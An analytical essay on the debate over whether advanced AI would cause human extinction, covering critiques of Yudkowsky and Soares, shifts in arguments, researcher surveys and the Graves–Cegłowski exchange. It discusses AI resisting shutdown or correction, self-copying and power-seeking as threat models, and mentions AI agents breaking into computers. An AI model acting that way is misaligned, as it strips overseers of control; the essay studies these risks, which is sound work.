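In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book did not retreat to a modest claim, and Goertzel objected that it went too far. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination", in a passage that Clark quotes with approval in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025). One argument he objected to was about a mind chosen at random from all possible minds. Garfinkel's aeroplane example is a good answer to that argument, because engineers don't choose at random.

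Other critics complained that the conclusion had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. They said Yudkowsky had developed his theory with hand-written AI in mind, then applied it to deep learning with very few changes. One of them could find no public explanation of the switch. In the newer version, the danger is that engineers produce an AI through training and nobody writes its goals. Some critics think this could count against the argument because, for instance, a system trained on human writing might pick up some human values along with the language.

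Both methods could be dangerous, since people may write goals badly and training may produce goals that nobody intended. But if every way of building AI leads to the same conclusion, critics can reasonably ask what a reassuring method would look like. Russell's answer is a machine that is unsure what people want and lets them correct it.

### Telling revision from evasion

People ought to change their arguments when they learn something, so a change by itself doesn't prove evasion. It looks evasive if the same person held both positions, didn't admit the change, and stayed just as confident after losing some of the support for their conclusion. The table applies this test to the changes above.

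| Date | Change | Admitted? | Did confidence follow the support? | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2000 | Yudkowsky goes from building advanced AI to warning against it | Yes | Yes, he lost faith in his early work and grew more worried | Yes |
| 2008–2015 | Omohundro's "will resist" becomes Armstrong's "might" | No | Unclear | No |
| 1998–2017 | "Seed AI" becomes "capability gain" | Yes | No sign of a fall | Yes |
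| 2014–2019 | Bostrom's sudden jump gives way to Christiano and Grace's gradual loss of control | Adamczewski documented it | Partly, since the conclusion became weaker | No |
| By 2020 | Garfinkel comes to doubt classic arguments that had once convinced him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | MIRI stresses making an AI act on human values, after years of stressing how hard they are to specify | No, MIRI's side denied any change | No sign of a fall | Mostly |
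| 2025 | Yudkowsky's theory moves from hand-written AI to deep learning | Not clearly, according to critics | No sign of a fall | Yes |

Christiano didn't evade anything by disagreeing with Bostrom. But a community's views can change even if none of its members changes their mind. Someone who donated because Bostrom warned of a sudden jump in AI capabilities may find, five years later, that the people spending the money are persuaded by a different argument. This was Garfinkel's concern, and it remains even if the different arguments came from different people.

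The changes of 2023 and 2025 look most like evasion. But Yudkowsky could reasonably remain as confident as before if the arguments he abandoned had never mattered much to him. Outsiders can check this only if he said beforehand how much they mattered.

Graves did something close to that in January 2017, when he named five beliefs on which his view depended. One was orthogonality. The others were that more computing ability brings more power, that machines could improve themselves with doubling times closer to weeks than years, that companies have strong incentives to build autonomous maximizers, and that a problem-solver without empathy is easier to build than one with it. If Graves later gave up the fast doubling times and was just as worried, anyone could cite the list as evidence that his case had changed. Etzioni's signs that human-level AI is getting close allow the same check on a skeptic.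 If they appear and he is no more worried, proponents can accuse him of changing his criteria.

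## Does misunderstanding explain the disagreement?

Proponents often suspected that critics had never properly encountered the argument about a machine's goals. If that fully explained the disagreement, critics who read the argument should have changed their minds. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically on the critics of 2016 and 2017, but researchers have tested something similar on other people.

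### Researchers who read Russell's argument

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about Russell's argument from Edge (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. Katja Grace's team asked the question again, with new samples, in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

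In the repeats, the excerpt opens with Russell's remark that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness". It then covers the two problems, the variables pushed to extreme values, and King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Anyone who read it knew that the question wasn't about a robot becoming conscious and hostile.

| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2023 | 2022 | 2016 |
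|---|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| No, not an important one | 9% | 14% | 19% |
| Yes, moderately important | 32% | 24% | 31% |
| Yes, important (2016) or very important | 41% | 37% | 34% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field | 13% | 21% | 5% |

In 2016, 30% of the researchers dismissed the argument right after reading it, while 70% saw a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought it less valuable to work on this problem now than on other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% thought the problem mattered but that other work was more valuable at the time. That is close to the position behind Etzioni's survey. Russell's excerpt doesn't mention dates, so it gives no reason to abandon that position.

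By 2023, 30% of respondents thought work on the problem was less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and 31% thought it was more valuable. The share who thought the problem was harder than others in AI had risen from 33% to 57%.

Some people who answered "not important" may have believed the danger was real. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on LessWrong, called it crazy not to rank the problem among the field's most important. The same page quotes a different standard, by which a problem is important only if "you have a reasonable attack" on it. Someone who used that standard in 2016 could have accepted the argument and still answered "not important" because they thought the problem was hopeless.

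The researchers' views on the intelligence explosion barely changed. Grace's team showed some of them a short argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2016 and 2023, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. Over the same period, the share who put Russell's problem in the top two categories rose from 39% to 54%. So researchers could take the argument about goals more seriously without becoming more convinced of an explosion, as one would expect if the two arguments are separate.

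None of this shows that reading Russell changed anybody's mind. Grace's team didn't ask people's opinions before showing them the excerpt, and had no comparison group who never saw it. The later samples also contained different people, who had seen several more years of progress in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, doesn't help here because, according to AI Impacts, the survey changed the wording of too many questions.

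A researcher could also agree with the excerpt without accepting everything proponents need. Russell says that the machine's solution "may be highly undesirable", which is a much weaker claim than that it could cause human extinction, and the excerpt leaves out premise 5, that the machine could defeat attempts to correct it. A researcher could call the problem very important and still expect engineers to solve it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the fuller account of the 2023 survey, reports a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

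Those researchers doubted a specific part of the argument, instrumental convergence, or at least doubted that it would show up in real systems within twenty years. Of those surveyed, 82% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. But they rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven traits listed, and it was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

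Many researchers, in turn, attributed concerns about AI to misunderstanding. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely". These respondents may have been thinking of the general public, since the same survey found so much concern among researchers themselves.

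### Who answered, and what they already knew

Only 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Her best evidence is that people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. The results of a fourth survey, held in 2024, were still unpublished when she wrote this in October 2025.

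A worse problem is that estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on which of two ways they were asked. Seeing examples of other unlikely events made people's estimates much lower. So the 5% is good evidence that many researchers didn't dismiss the risk, but it doesn't reliably show how large they thought it was.

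In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether they knew ideas like instrumental convergence. Only 21% had heard of it, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This is the best evidence for the proponents' complaint, because it suggests that many people who dismissed the risk had never come across a central part of the case for it.

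But worry can also cause familiarity, since people read about things that frighten them and skip what sounds silly. People can also worry without knowing the term. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so more than half of the experts must have agreed without having heard of instrumental convergence. Someone can also understand why a coffee robot would avoid being switched off without knowing the philosophical term for this behavior.

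Field found that the experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they can't control. Defining instrumental convergence wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the concept describes how an agent would behave and the first camp doesn't expect to build an agent.

### Eight weeks of argument and an hour at Harvard

The Forecasting Research Institute came closest to a direct test. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes its project in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group were all experts in relevant fields, and the skeptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for the questions that divided them.

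| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The skeptics hardly changed their estimate. The concerned group lowered theirs by more, but it was still more than 150 times as high. Participants put in between 25 and 100 hours each, and the institute thought misunderstanding was unlikely to explain their disagreement.

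The skeptics and the concerned group also disagreed surprisingly little about the near future. One of the best questions they found was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would report that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, in a broader sense that included a collapse in population or well-being. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how quickly the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs.

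Twenty-two people is a very small sample, and the institute picked them because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The skeptics were also not the critics of 2016. Still, the project shows that people can study the argument for weeks and reject its conclusion. LeCun also rejected it after his shorter debate with Russell.

Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 more, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

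| Already familiar with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the effect, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. Kestin and Soares note that people who came to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were not typical, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Ten experts are also too few to show much, especially since only two changed their answers.

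Unlike Field, they found no clear link between familiarity and concern before the event. Afterward, the less familiar people were more worried, the opposite of Field's pattern. The two samples are too different for the results to contradict each other, but together the results make it hard to claim that knowing the arguments reliably makes people more afraid.

Researchers as a group have probably grown more worried since 2023. In that year, 35% told Grace's team that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, though the questions differ too much for a precise comparison. Events such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers in 2026 may have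 persuaded more researchers than any argument did.

### Different opponents in mind

The two sides often talked past each other in 2016 and 2017, probably because each was responding to the arguments it had encountered. Etzioni had seen the headlines about AI wiping out humanity, and Brooks had met people who answered every objection by making the machine more powerful. Proponents had read Bostrom's book and judged every criticism by whether it applied to the book. This explanation is partly guesswork, because the critics rarely wrote down what they had read.

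In his reply to Cegłowski, published by MIRI, Graves agreed that the complaint about slippery definitions was "true for a lot of low-grade futurism out there", but not, as far as he knew, of Bostrom. Both men could be right, because Cegłowski was warning an audience of web developers about an idea they were likely to meet in its cruder forms, while Graves wanted to know whether its best form was true.

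Defending the best version of an argument is a sensible way to find out what is true, but it can seem evasive to someone who has just spent an evening arguing with a person who believes the worst version. Correcting newspaper accounts is also useful, but a proponent who never believed those accounts will feel ignored.

### Graves's five propositions

Graves listed five beliefs to try to get past this. He wanted both sides to look for what he called "cruxes", propositions they disagreed about where a change of mind would bring one side round to the other's view. Cegłowski had already disputed three of the five beliefs in his talk.

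| Graves would be more sympathetic if he stopped believing that | Cegłowski's objection | Graves's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can gain power without gaining benevolence | Complex minds probably have complex motives | Complex motives needn't be humane ones |
| More computing ability brings more power | Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s | People fought rats with clubs, then with poison and birth control |
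| Machines could improve themselves with doubling times closer to weeks than years | Nobody can become a great neurosurgeon by operating on their own brain | Software can install an improvement and restart |
| Companies have strong incentives to build maximizers | None | None needed |
| A problem-solver is easier to build without empathy | Only a remark that emotions seem to affect thinking a great deal | None |

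The emu example is a stronger objection than it sounds, because it shows that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee a win in any single encounter. Graves's answer was about what happens over many encounters, so it works for a machine that gets many tries and is weaker for one that people would switch off after its first failure.

Cegłowski had two more objections to the third proposition. One was that intelligent creatures need long childhoods, and the first AI would have to learn from people at human speed. Graves replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years sees about 100,000, roughly as many as Britain's health service sees in 3.6 hours. A machine trained on one year of the service's records would have about 50,000 years of medical experience. This reply is strong where records exist, but much weaker where a machine has to try something new and wait for the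 result.

The other was that the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* included a brilliant professor and still couldn't build a boat, because human ability depends on a whole civilization. Graves thought this favoured the machine, because a single rack of computers might hold several villages of Einsteins, each able to pass on a new skill to the others at once.

These are disagreements about facts, and each man could hold his position without having misunderstood the other. Graves's list also invited further discussion; he wrote that they would need "a longer back-and-forth" to agree on what was crucial. But lists like this work only if both people are willing to follow the argument wherever it goes, and Cegłowski had given reasons not to.

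### The visitors in funny robes

Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine people in robes and beads who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems airtight. On Idle Words, he used "inside view" for examining their reasons and "outside view" for noticing that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thought a sensible person should shut the door even if they can't say where the argument goes wrong.

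He had a personal reason for this. As a young man he used to drive home through Vermont forests listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and pull over under a streetlight, convinced that aliens were about to abduct him. He concluded that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". He also borrowed Scott Alexander's phrase "epistemic learned helplessness" for the point at which someone who has believed a series of contradictory theories stops trusting the feeling of being convinced.

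He thought belief in AI risk looked bad from the outside. Believers promised immortality, predicted the end of the world and asked for money. They also tended to believe in brain uploading, galactic expansion and the idea that we live in a computer simulation. He said that people who reach preposterous conclusions by "a long chain of abstract reasoning", and feel sure of them, shouldn't be running a culture.

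Graves replied for MIRI that beliefs often held together are still separate, so somebody can worry about AI while thinking that tiny molecular machines are impossible. Graves added that, if appearances count, Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also took the problem seriously. Graves also argued that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on whether they liked Leo Szilard's temperament.

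Graves's main point was that an outside argument works equally well against true and false ideas. A person can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that it makes 5, but can point to a mistake only in what the second clown says. If the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, people taking the outside view would have dismissed him too. Graves granted that when experiments are cheap, people can safely reject every unprecedented idea and wait for the results, but he argued that they can't do this when a failed experiment could be a catastrophe.

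Graves is right that the robes don't reveal a false premise. But Cegłowski was asking how much a listener should trust an argument that seems good, and that depends on the listener. Suppose 1% of strange and alarming predictions are true. A listener who is convinced by 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones should give a prediction that convinces them only a 1.5% chance of being true. A listener who is convinced by 90% of the true ones but only 1% of the false ones should give it a 48% chance. Cegłowski thought most of us are like the first listener where AI is concerned, and Graves hoped careful argument could make people more like the second.

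Two people can understand every step of a long argument, think each step more likely than not, and still disagree about whether to be frightened. Someone who gives each of the five premises a 90% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give all five together 59%, while someone who gives each 55% should give them only 5%.

The Harvard audience fits either man's view. Proponents can say that the newcomers learned something, and Cegłowski could say that a good speaker swayed them. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to give a similar audience an equally good talk for the other side and see whether the newcomers moved as far in the opposite direction.
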